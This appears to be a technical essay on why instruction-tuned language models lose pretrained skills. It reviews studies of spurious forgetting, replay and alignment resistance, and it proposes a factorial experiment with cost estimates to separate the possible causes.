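The tuned model went back to twists sooner than the control, but the control had overtaken it by the end. Anyone who compared the two only after 3,000 updates would have concluded that pretraining had no lasting effect. Without the control, a reader might have attributed all of the rise to a hidden ability.

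The percentages are weak evidence. Nearly all the published ones are multiples of a sixteenth, so each may come from only 16 stories. The gap after 30 updates would then be nine stories against five. The models' prediction error is better evidence. In the tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 updates to a level that the controls never reached.

A chatty answering style could be a wrapper of this kind around GPT-3's reading skill. But Jain and colleagues built the shortcut into their data, so the network still benefited from counting *a*. PPO did not similarly reward GPT-3 for continuing to translate French.

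### Facts that come back

Facts are a cleaner test than skills because a model can't work them out. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 of them, then trained it to answer questions about the same people. After that, they trained it to answer questions about 20,000 people it had never seen.

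Within the first 150 updates on the new people, accuracy on the old ones fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from different points in training, retrained each on half of the old questions for a single pass, and tested it on the other half. The copy taken after 150 updates got nearly all of these right, and the copy taken at the end of training on the new people got 96% right.

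The retraining can't have taught the model the answers, because the retraining data didn't include them. It must have restored something more general, which Zheng and colleagues call *task alignment*, the model's ability to apply what it knows to a task. They call the whole effect *spurious forgetting*. But the retraining used half of the old questions, which would be about 300,000 if there was one for each attribute of each person, so this experiment doesn't show that a handful of examples would have been enough. The missing 4% may also be facts that the model really lost.

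They found similar swings in a model that people use. When they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on a series of eight tasks, its accuracy on a task sometimes dropped as low as zero, then rose again while it trained on later tasks.

Palit and colleagues found that a model partly recovered lost facts without any retraining on old material. The model first learned facts about two groups of invented people, A and B, whose answers came from separate lists (different cities, for example). They then trained it on new people whose answers all came from B's list. Recall of facts about A collapsed, partly recovered while the model was still training on the new people, and later declined slowly. When the new answers came from both lists, recall declined slowly for both A and B, without a collapse.

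To explain this, Palit and colleagues built a minimal model of memory in which each fact $i$ has a key

$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

The part $\mu$ is common to all the facts, much as "The hometown of ... is" is common to many sentences, and $e_i$ belongs to one fact alone. The number $\alpha$ sets how much the keys share. Early in training on new facts, the network's internal state $h_a$ for an old fact $a$ changes at a rate of approximately

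$$\dot h_a=-\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average error signal from the new facts. Nothing on the right depends on $a$, so all the old facts move together in one direction. This pushes the model's answers towards the list that the new people use, and A's answers lose out. But the old facts keep their positions relative to one another, so the information that tells them apart survives.

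The recovery depends on *normalization*, a step in which the network rescales its internal state to a fixed size. As the common shift grows, it leaves less room for the part of the state that identifies each fact. This does no harm while the model still gets the new facts wrong, but it becomes harmful once the model has learned them, and training then reverses the shift. When Palit and colleagues removed normalization from the minimal model, the collapse was permanent.

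They also tested the explanation by subtracting the average change from the full model's outputs, which removed the collapse of A entirely. Only the slow decline remained, and they attribute it to small changes, specific to each fact, that accumulate over training.

Results were more mixed for OLMo 2 1B, an open model pretrained on real text. Palit and colleagues tracked its recall of facts it already knew while they trained it on one of two kinds of new fact. When the new facts were random details about invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered. When the new facts were the manufacturers of real products, recall fell and did not recover on its own. The researchers suggest that a product's type hints at its manufacturer, so the shared shift stays useful and training does not reverse it.

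Even so, most of the old facts in the second case were still in the model. Palit and colleagues removed the strongest direction from the change that training had made to each weight matrix, and most of the old facts returned. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edited model also lost some of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model had at the same accuracy on new ones.

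If the same two processes operate in instruction tuning, a single benchmark score can reflect both a quick loss of access and a slower, lasting loss. The gradual decline on DROP and SQuADv2 during OpenAI's 512,000-episode run looks more like the lasting loss, though nobody has published a recovery test on that model. Also, no single fact-specific change could destroy reading comprehension, because it is not a list of facts.

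### The pull of pretraining

If the old abilities are still there, a tuned model might become more like its base model again with further training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that this should happen because the base model learned from far more text than is used in tuning.

Their argument treats a language model as a compressor. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode, so a model that predicts a text well can also store it in less space. Ji and colleagues imagine a model of limited size that has to compress the pretraining text and the tuning data together. It does best overall by fitting the larger set well. When a third, much smaller dataset disturbs the model, its fit to the two earlier sets worsens in inverse proportion to their sizes:

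$$|D_{\text{pre}}|\,\Delta_{\text{pre}}\;\propto\;|D_{\text{tune}}|\,\Delta_{\text{tune}}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of a dataset and $\Delta$ is the change in the KL divergence between the model and that dataset. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

GPT-3's pretraining text was roughly 480,000 times as long as OpenAI's demonstrations. If this argument is right, a little more training on other data should disturb what the model learned from the demonstrations hundreds of thousands of times more than what it learned in pretraining.

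That can't be literally true of InstructGPT. The derivation assumes a model that fits all its datasets at once, weighted by size, whereas a model being tuned is no longer trained on its pretraining text and adapts to the newest data. If pretraining constrained the model as strongly as the formula implies, plain PPO could hardly have lowered GPT-3's translation score by a third. The result also holds only up to a constant factor and relies on an assumption about how text is distributed that Ji and colleagues list as their main theoretical limitation.

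Ji and colleagues' experiments test the idea more loosely. In one, they tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews and then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. The models that had seen more positive reviews wrote more positive text at first, but their positivity fell faster after tuning on a small number of negative reviews. The decline then leveled off, which they take to mean that the models had come close to their pretrained behavior.

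They ran the same test on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. In larger models, the first drop was faster and the later decline was slower. Versions of TinyLlama pretrained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens showed the same pattern with more pretraining. So both a bigger model and more pretraining seem to make tuned behavior easier to undo.

In another experiment, researchers saved copies of a model at several points during supervised tuning, then trained later copies to imitate earlier ones and earlier copies to imitate later ones. In all 27 comparisons, the training loss was lower when the later copy imitated the earlier one. But the two directions use different target texts, and the loss may be lower only because the earlier copy's text is easier to predict. Some of the differences are also tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

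This evidence concerns how stable a model's new behavior is. Ji and colleagues measured properties such as the tone of a review, but did not test whether a lost skill, such as translation, returned. A model that starts writing negative reviews hasn't necessarily returned to its base behavior, because negative reviews aren't a sample of pretraining text. The dataset-size argument is therefore better evidence that a small amount of feedback makes the gains fragile than that it caused the losses.

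### Base-like text from a tuned model

Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, tried more directly to recover a base model (VentureBeat, 2025). He took gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025, and trained it further on ordinary web documents. He reasoned that if most of the pretrained knowledge was still in the weights, a very small change should be enough to bring back base-like behavior. The resulting model continued text instead of answering questions, and it no longer wrote out its reasoning by default.

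Morris claimed to have recovered the base model's distribution "with some error", not its original weights. The tuning had left traces. The new model sometimes still behaved like a polite chatbot if the prompt looked like a conversation, and it could still work through reasoning tasks in OpenAI's original chat format, though less well than before.

Text that looks like a base model's doesn't prove that lost abilities have returned. Training on web pages will teach almost any language model to write like a web page, including one that never had the original model's skills. To show recovery, Morris would have needed scores from before and after his training on tasks where tuning had hurt gpt-oss, and ideally the original base model's scores for comparison. VentureBeat describes only short tests. In one, the model reproduced three of six book excerpts, which suggests that memorized text had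 survived, but VentureBeat doesn't say whether the tuned model could have done the same with a suitable prompt.

In at least one case, a seemingly lost ability could be recovered without retraining. *Forgetting in Language Models* reports that Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small tuned model from Meta, writes text like its pretraining data when the prompt contains only the marker that opens a document. Its outputs included the title of a clinical trial report, a passage on the history of Cinderella and the first lines of a Python program. Evidently, tuning had not erased the model's ability to write this way.

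This text also carried useful information about the model's other abilities. When the researchers trained the same model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, its scores on science and general-knowledge tests fell. Penalizing changes to its predictions on its own base-like text prevented almost all the loss. This method is a form of replay, so it shows how to preserve abilities during training but not how to recover them afterwards.

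### Evidence of real loss

A commenter in a forum discussion of GPT-4 argued that a tuned model should still contain all of its base model's abilities. GPT-4's score on the AP Calculus BC exam had dropped by 9 percentage points after RLHF, and the commenter thought that a prompt far from the RLHF data might recover those points. The commenter reasoned that OpenAI's tuning seems to include some ordinary training to maintain knowledge, that a penalty can keep the tuned model close to its base, and that large models appear to have enough spare capacity to learn the new task while keeping the old ones. The commenter conceded that none of this was proven.

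The first two reasons are weaker than they look, because neither replay nor a KL penalty fully protected GPT-3's old skills in OpenAI's experiments. The argument from spare capacity is stronger, at least for large models, but having room for a skill doesn't guarantee that training will preserve it.

*Forgetting in Language Models* provides the clearest evidence of real loss, in a model with no spare capacity. It reports that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter. In the experiment, very small models were pretrained and then trained on Spanish, with a penalty for any change in their predictions on text they had generated before the Spanish training. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. A 6-million-parameter model pretrained on about 17,000 tokens per parameter got worse at English as it improved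 at Spanish, and adjusting the penalty only improved one language at the expense of the other.

The penalty makes this evidence convincing. If the second model's English had only become hard to access, training that directly rewarded the model for keeping its old predictions should have kept them accessible without much hindering its Spanish. In related runs with a strong penalty, other nearly full models forgot less but never reached the target for Spanish, even after 100 passes through the data.

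InstructGPT was probably nowhere near this limit. GPT-3 chooses each token from about 50,000, so a token carries at most 16 bits, and the 620,000 tokens of demonstrations contain at most about 10 million bits. Even the 1.3-billion-parameter model could store between 2.6 and 5.2 billion bits. Memorizing every demonstration would have taken less than 0.4% of that capacity, far too little to explain the loss of a sixth of the model's reading score.

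This doesn't rule out erasure, because a network can lose old information without being full. In Palit and colleagues' account of the slow decline, the model's answer for each old fact drifts towards the answers for the new facts with the most similar keys. This can happen even in a model with spare capacity, because nothing in the new training makes it store the new facts separately.

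## Experiments that would separate the explanations

The studies of forgetting are hard to combine because each used different models, data and tests. Many also changed two possible causes at once, as OpenAI did when it moved from SFT to PPO. A *factorial experiment* avoids these problems by training a model for every combination of the possible causes. Researchers can then measure each cause's effect while the others stay the same, and see whether one has a larger effect when another is present.

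### The design

This version tests seven possible causes and is small enough for a university group to run.

| Possible cause | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Unique feedback prompts | 3,000 | 48,000 |
| Updates (32 prompts each) | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| Task coverage | Mostly writing and chat | The same number of prompts, spread over many tasks |
| Parameters | 1 billion | 4 billion |
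| Pretraining tokens | 80 billion | 320 billion |
| Added text | None | Original text (a third setting adds unrelated text) |
| Objective | Imitate preferred responses | Maximize a reward model's score |

Six causes have two settings each and one has three, which makes 192 combinations. Training each combination with three random seeds takes 576 runs.

Imitation and reinforcement learning usually use different feedback, so this experiment would give both the same ranked pairs of responses. All models would first go through the same short round of supervised tuning, and researchers would save and test them at that stage, which OpenAI's published benchmark scores leave out. Half the models would then imitate the preferred response in each pair. For the other half, researchers would train a reward model on the pairs and then run PPO on the same prompts. Every reward model would have 4 billion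 parameters, so that no model would train against a reward model smaller than itself, unlike the 175B GPT-3, which did.

Differences in learning rate could confound the comparison. In *A Deafening Silence*, the 12B Pythia model had forgotten less after 160 million tokens of tuning (0.076 nats) than the 6.9B model had after 40 million (0.238 nats), although it was tuned on more text per parameter. The 12B model also trained at a third of the 6.9B model's learning rate, so the lower rate may explain some or all of the difference.

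Researchers should therefore choose a rate for each model in a small preliminary search, then compare models both after the same number of updates and at the same level of skill on the new task. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) made the second kind of comparison, using benchmark scores at a fixed loss on the tuning data. That loss must be measured on held-out feedback data alone, because replayed text can lower it. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) trained models on medical text and reached a training loss of 1.47 with 50% replay, compared with 2.10 without replay. The replay model's loss was lower because half of its training text was familiar, but it had adapted less well to medicine.

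### Data size and training length

Collecting more feedback usually means training for longer, so the experiment has to vary the amount of feedback and the length of training separately. Training for 1,500 updates covers the small feedback set 16 times or the large set once, and training for 6,000 updates covers them 64 times or 4 times. Comparing the two sets after the same number of updates shows the effect of more distinct prompts, and comparing 1,500 with 6,000 updates on the same set shows the effect of longer training.

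Qi, Nie and colleagues came close to separating the explanations in *EvoLM* (2025). They tuned a 1B model on 100,000 mathematics examples, making between 1 and 32 passes through the data. Math accuracy leveled off after about 8 passes, while scores on code, logic, tables and common sense peaked after 2 to 4 passes and then fell. In a second series, they made a single pass through 50,000 to 400,000 examples. Math accuracy kept rising as the number of examples grew, while the other scores fluctuated or declined.

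The second series still mixes the amount of data with the length of training, because every added example adds training. But four passes over 100,000 examples should take as many updates as one pass over 400,000, so comparing those two models would isolate the effect of the number of distinct examples. Qi and colleagues released their models, so nobody would have to train new ones.

Even the full design can't vary everything independently, because the number of distinct prompts and the number of updates together determine the number of passes over the data. If adding prompts helps at a fixed number of updates, the reason could be that the model sees more distinct prompts or that it repeats each one less.

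Model size and pretraining have the same problem. The 1B models in the design have 80 and 320 pretraining tokens per parameter, and the 4B models have 20 and 80. If a model forgets because pretraining has used up its capacity, the two models with 80 tokens per parameter should have used about the same share of their capacity and should lose similar shares of their skills.

### A control for replay

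Replay combines original text, next-token prediction and extra training. To separate their effects, a third group of runs would add the same number of tokens of unrelated text, with the same loss and weight. For a model pretrained on educational web pages in English, the unrelated text might be Finnish news. If the training data is published, researchers can check how much of this kind of text the model had already seen.

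Without this control, replay could succeed for reasons that have little to do with memory. Kotha and Liang found that replay improved performance on the new task even when the number of training steps stayed fixed. They suggest that replay slightly reduces an instability in the first few steps of tuning and may keep the model from overfitting to a few noisy examples. Unrelated text could plausibly have both effects.

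Training on unrelated text can increase forgetting too. In its Verilog experiment, *Forgetting in Language Models* also tested replaying text from OLMo 3's training data, because Meta hasn't published Llama's original text. Ordinary next-token training on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than adding no text. But a KL penalty for changing the model's predictions on the same text prevented almost all the forgetting.

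The researchers suggest that next-token training forced the model to learn a new distribution, while the penalty only required it to keep its existing predictions. If they are right, original text may protect a model mainly because the model already predicts it well. A few extra runs with a KL penalty on the unrelated text would test this.

Researchers should also match the two kinds of added text by the number of tokens the model learns to predict, not by the number of documents. *Forget About It* (2025) added mathematics replay to training on law questions without changing the law training or the number of updates. Replay was 1% of the input but about 11% of the predicted tokens, because the law answers were short.

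### What to measure

| Measurement | Method |
|---|---|
| Preference | Compare answers to new instructions with those of the base model, with and without a good few-shot prompt. A model judges all of them and people check a sample. |
| Old skills | Ask the same questions zero-shot and few-shot, with both written answers and multiple choice. |
| Original text | Measure prediction loss on held-out passages, separately for each kind of text. |
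| Variety | Sample 16 answers to each prompt and compare their wording and meaning. |
| Recovery | Give 100 updates of practice on some of the old questions, then test on others. |

For old skills, researchers should count individual questions lost and gained, and allow for how much each model had to lose. Harmon and colleagues calculate the largest possible share of forgotten questions as

$$F_{\max}=\frac{ka-1}{k-1}$$

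where $a$ is accuracy before tuning and $k$ is the number of options. With four options, a base model that scores 40% really knows about 20% of the answers, and one that scores 70% knows about 60%. Forgetting 10% of all the questions would cost the first model half of what it knew and the second only a sixth.

On tasks with right answers, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is a useful measure of variety. Qi and colleagues found that this chance fell sharply after more than four passes of PPO, while the share of correct attempts kept rising on problems the model solved at least once.

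The recovery run needs two controls, a model that never had the skill and the untuned base model. The base model shows how much any capable model gains from the same practice. An early pretraining checkpoint could serve as the model without the skill. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) studies the order in which skills emerge in several open models, using about 20 checkpoints of each. But an early checkpoint is an imperfect control because it may learn everything more slowly.

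### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how each change should affect the losses on old skills if a single explanation fully accounted for them. An asterisk marks a prediction that at least one other explanation shares, so observing that result alone would not distinguish those explanations.

| Change | Too few prompts | Feedback too narrow | Original text missing | Model too small or full | Reward objective |
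|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times the prompts, same updates | Smaller | No change | No change | Larger | No change |
| 4 times the updates, same prompts | Larger* | Larger* | Larger* | Larger* | Larger* |
| Broader tasks: skills they include | No change | Smaller* | Smaller* | Larger | No change |
| Broader tasks: skills they leave out | No change | Smaller | No change | Larger | No change |
| More parameters | No change | No change | No change | Smaller | No change |
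| Longer pretraining | No change | No change | No change | Larger | No change |
| Original text added | Smaller* | Smaller* | Smaller* | No change | Smaller* |
| Unrelated text added | Smaller* | No change | No change | Larger | Smaller* |
| Imitation instead of reward | No change | No change | No change | No change | Smaller |

Longer training should increase the losses whatever their cause, so it can't distinguish between the explanations. Adding original training text would help little more, because four of the five explanations predict that it reduces the losses. It could restore missing practice, prevent overfitting to a few prompts, or balance the reward with the old objective.

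Narrow feedback and missing original text are the hardest two explanations to separate, because in either case tuning may not exercise the old skills. The broad feedback should include some of the tested skills, such as reading comprehension, and leave out others, such as science questions. If variety itself protects the old skills, neither score should fall much. If only the science score falls, a model needs to practice a skill during tuning to keep it, whether the practice comes from the feedback or the original text.

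The table leaves out the view that GPT-3 could already follow instructions, because that view is about gains from tuning rather than losses. If it is right, preference for the tuned model's answers should level off after a few thousand training prompts, and a well-written prompt should bring the base model close to the tuned one.

The important comparison for output variety is between models trained by imitation and models trained with PPO. If the PPO objective narrows the outputs, they should be less varied than those of the imitation models, even with 48,000 prompts. Labelers' taste for familiar text could also explain that result. Repeating the comparison with rewards for verifiably correct answers would remove the labelers' influence.

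### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose researchers measure how many points each model loses on a reading test and get the following results, which are invented.

| Prompts | 1B, no replay | 4B, no replay | 1B, replay | 4B, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 14 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 48,000 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

A *main effect* is the average change from one setting to the other. Without replay, the main effect of more prompts is

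$$\frac{10+6}{2}-\frac{14+8}{2}=-3$$

and the main effect of a larger model is

$$\frac{8+6}{2}-\frac{14+10}{2}=-5$$

The *interaction* measures whether more prompts help one model more than the other. Adding prompts reduces the loss by 2 points in the large model and 4 in the small one, so the interaction is $(6-8)-(10-14)=2$. With replay, the main effects shrink to −1 and −2 and the interaction is 0. Replay lowers the average loss from 9.5 points to 2.5.

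Replay has the largest effect here, which fits the idea that the original text was missing. Other explanations predict that too, so the next step is to look at the runs with unrelated text. An average loss of about 9 points in those runs would mean that the original text specifically matters, while a loss of about 3 would mean that almost any text works.

If the losses with 48,000 prompts were close to zero in both models, a shortage of prompts would be the best explanation. If the losses were close to zero in the 4B model and high in the 1B model whatever the number of prompts, the results would favor model size. If more prompts raised the 1B model's loss from 14 to 18 points but left the 4B model's at 8, the 1B model would probably lack room for both old and new skills.

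The interaction also depends on whether we measure the reduction in points or as a percentage. More prompts remove 4 of the small model's 14 points and 2 of the large model's 8. As percentages, these reductions are 29% and 25%, so the interaction nearly disappears.

Random variation between runs can create or hide any of these patterns. If scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points and each cell is run once, a main effect has a standard deviation of 2 points and the interaction has one of 4. The effect of −3 for more prompts would then be weak evidence, and an interaction of 2 would be indistinguishable from noise. Three runs per cell would reduce these standard deviations to about 1.2 and 2.3 points. Reducing the interaction's standard deviation to 1 point would take 16 runs per cell.

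The full experiment has an advantage here because every run contributes to every comparison. With 576 runs and the same noise, the estimate of an ordinary two-setting main effect has a standard deviation of about 0.17 points. But repeating the tuning can't correct for a peculiar base model. If only one 4B model exists, anything odd about its pretraining will look like an effect of size.

Results from Qi and colleagues show how hard it is to interpret single scores. They trained 1B models on 50 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, with different amounts of replay, and then tuned them. Accuracy on school word problems was 19.3% with no replay, 16.2% with 1.6 billion replayed tokens, 21.0% with 8 billion and 15.2% with 16 billion. They conclude that a modest amount of replay works best. They may be right, but the scores fall, rise and fall again as replay increases, which could be partly due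 to chance.

### The three LessWrong proposals

rpglover64 proposed three experiments of a different kind, which follow the tuning process or compare its results instead of changing the suspected causes.

The first experiment is to save copies of the model during tuning and give each one at least 100 new instructions, recording how often it follows them and how often it merely continues the text. This would show when the model starts following instructions, and adding a reading test would show whether its reading gets worse at the same time. If the model followed most instructions after 200 updates but its reading didn't get worse until update 2,000, that would mean following instructions doesn't in itself damage reading, and stopping early might avoid the loss.

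The timing wouldn't show where the behavior comes from, because training could bring out an existing ability just as suddenly as it could build a new one. With only a hundred test instructions, a gap of 10 points between two copies that each follow about half of them could also easily be luck.

Some copies of this kind already exist. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used the published checkpoints of OLMo2-7B-Instruct, which include one every 60 steps up to step 360. But they appear to come from the final stage of tuning, when the model could already follow instructions. To study the beginning of tuning, researchers would have to repeat the supervised stage and save their own copies.

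The second proposal is to take an answer from the tuned model and search for a prompt that makes the base model give the same answer. Success would prove that the base model can produce the answer, but perhaps only trivially, since the prompt could contain the answer and a request to repeat it. A soft prompt, which consists of optimized vectors instead of words, could also contain the answer, and this would be harder to notice. Twenty vectors of 4,096 numbers each give the optimizer about 82,000 numbers to adjust, far more than are needed to encode a short paragraph.

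A better version would search for one short prompt that works for many requests, then test it on new ones. OpenAI's few-shot prompt and URIAL are handwritten prompts of this kind. Running the same search on an early checkpoint would show how much the prompt itself contributes. These experiments would not explain the skills lost in tuning. To study those, the search should look for a prompt that makes the tuned model answer as well as its base did.

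The third proposal is to tune the model twice with the same data and reward model, changing only the order of the data, and look for prompts on which the two versions diverge. Their differences would measure how much results vary from run to run, which researchers need to know for every other comparison. They can't show which cause separates the tuned models from GPT-3, because both versions share the same starting model, data and reward model. Researchers should choose the test prompts in advance, because a long enough search will always find some prompts on which two models disagree.

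Checking whether both versions get the same questions wrong after training would be more informative. Suppose each version now misses 10% of the questions that the base model answered correctly. If these losses were independent, both versions would miss about 1% of those questions. An overlap of 7% would suggest that the base model or the feedback largely determines what is lost, though questions that the base model barely got right would be at risk in any run. Researchers could also choose the training orders deliberately, putting reading tasks first in one run and last in the other. If the model kept its reading ability only when those tasks came last, recent practice would be protecting it.

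### Open models and cost

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-3's weights or training data, so outsiders need other models. Five families are particularly useful.

| Models | What they allow | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EvoLM, 1B and 4B | Varying size and pretraining length separately | Too small for many skills |
| Pythia, 70M to 12B | Comparing sizes after the same pretraining | The smallest perform poorly |
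| OLMo 2, 1B to 32B | Testing a model after each tuning stage | Pretraining checkpoints come from different learning rates |
| OLMo 3, 7B and 32B | Comparing several kinds of tuning on one base | The kinds of tuning differ in more than the objective |
| Apertus 1.5, 8B | Repeating the tests on another developer's tuning | One size |

EvoLM suits the main experiment best. Qi and colleagues pretrained their models on between 10 and 320 billion tokens and fully decayed the learning rate in each run, which avoids the problem that Springer and colleagues had with OLMo-1B's checkpoints. They also released all their models and data. But the models were trained on educational web text and probably translate too poorly for a decline to be measurable. Translation would have to be tested in a smaller set of runs on OLMo 2 or OLMo 3.

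Pythia has the advantage that models of every size were trained on the same text in the same order, as *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) describes. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists OLMo 2 models at four sizes, with a base model and a copy after each tuning stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) announces a fuller release that includes every stage, checkpoint and piece of training data. Its 7B base model has three tuned lines, one for reasoning, one for conversation and one, RL-Zero, that skips supervised tuning and uses only reinforcement learning. *Represented but misread* (2026) has already compared these lines stage by stage, along with OLMo 2 and Apertus.

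The cost is modest with published base models. If a prompt and its response average 500 tokens, each of the longer runs processes 96 million tokens. Imitation takes about six operations per parameter per token, and PPO might take ten times as many because the model must generate responses and other models must score them. All 576 runs would need about $3\times10^{21}$ operations, less than half the number used to pretrain the largest EvoLM model. On processors that sustain $10^{14}$ operations per second, that is about 9,000 processor-hours, or under $30,000 at $3 an hour. Testing and recovery runs might double that cost, and human judges would add more.

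A pilot on small models could use even less compute. Bethune and colleagues fitted their formula to models of up to 334 million parameters, then predicted the loss on original text for larger models and datasets with an average error of 0.83%. The 334M model reached its best point on 3 million tokens in under 30 minutes on 4 processors, while the 1.27B model took up to 7 hours on 8. Results from small models may predict benchmark scores less accurately than they predict this loss.

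### Parts that researchers have already run

Bethune and colleagues' 1,500 runs come closest to a full factorial experiment. But they pretrained every model on 100 tokens per parameter, so the larger models were also pretrained on more text. Larger datasets also meant longer training. Every run lasted 12,000 steps, so comparing the models at the same step would remove the difference in training length without new runs.

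*Forgetting in Language Models* varied model size and the amount of pretraining separately, with and without replay. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less, but replay made a much bigger difference than size. Most of these models had fewer than 50 million parameters, and none of the experiments used reinforcement learning.

*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and found the opposite effect of size, with the 14B model performing worse than the 1.5B model after training. The researchers used LoRA instead of tuning the full model, so the conflict may come from the method rather than size. Replay reduced forgetting to about a third on average, which agrees with the other study.

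Qi and colleagues studied pretraining length, number of passes and number of examples, using PPO. But they rewarded correct mathematics, and after tuning they tested reasoning instead of using the general benchmarks they had used for the base models.

None of these four studies tested the old skills after training on a reward learned from human preferences with the number of prompts and the number of updates varied separately. A first attempt would need only a single 1B model, two prompt counts and two update counts. Running each of the four combinations three times would take 12 training runs.
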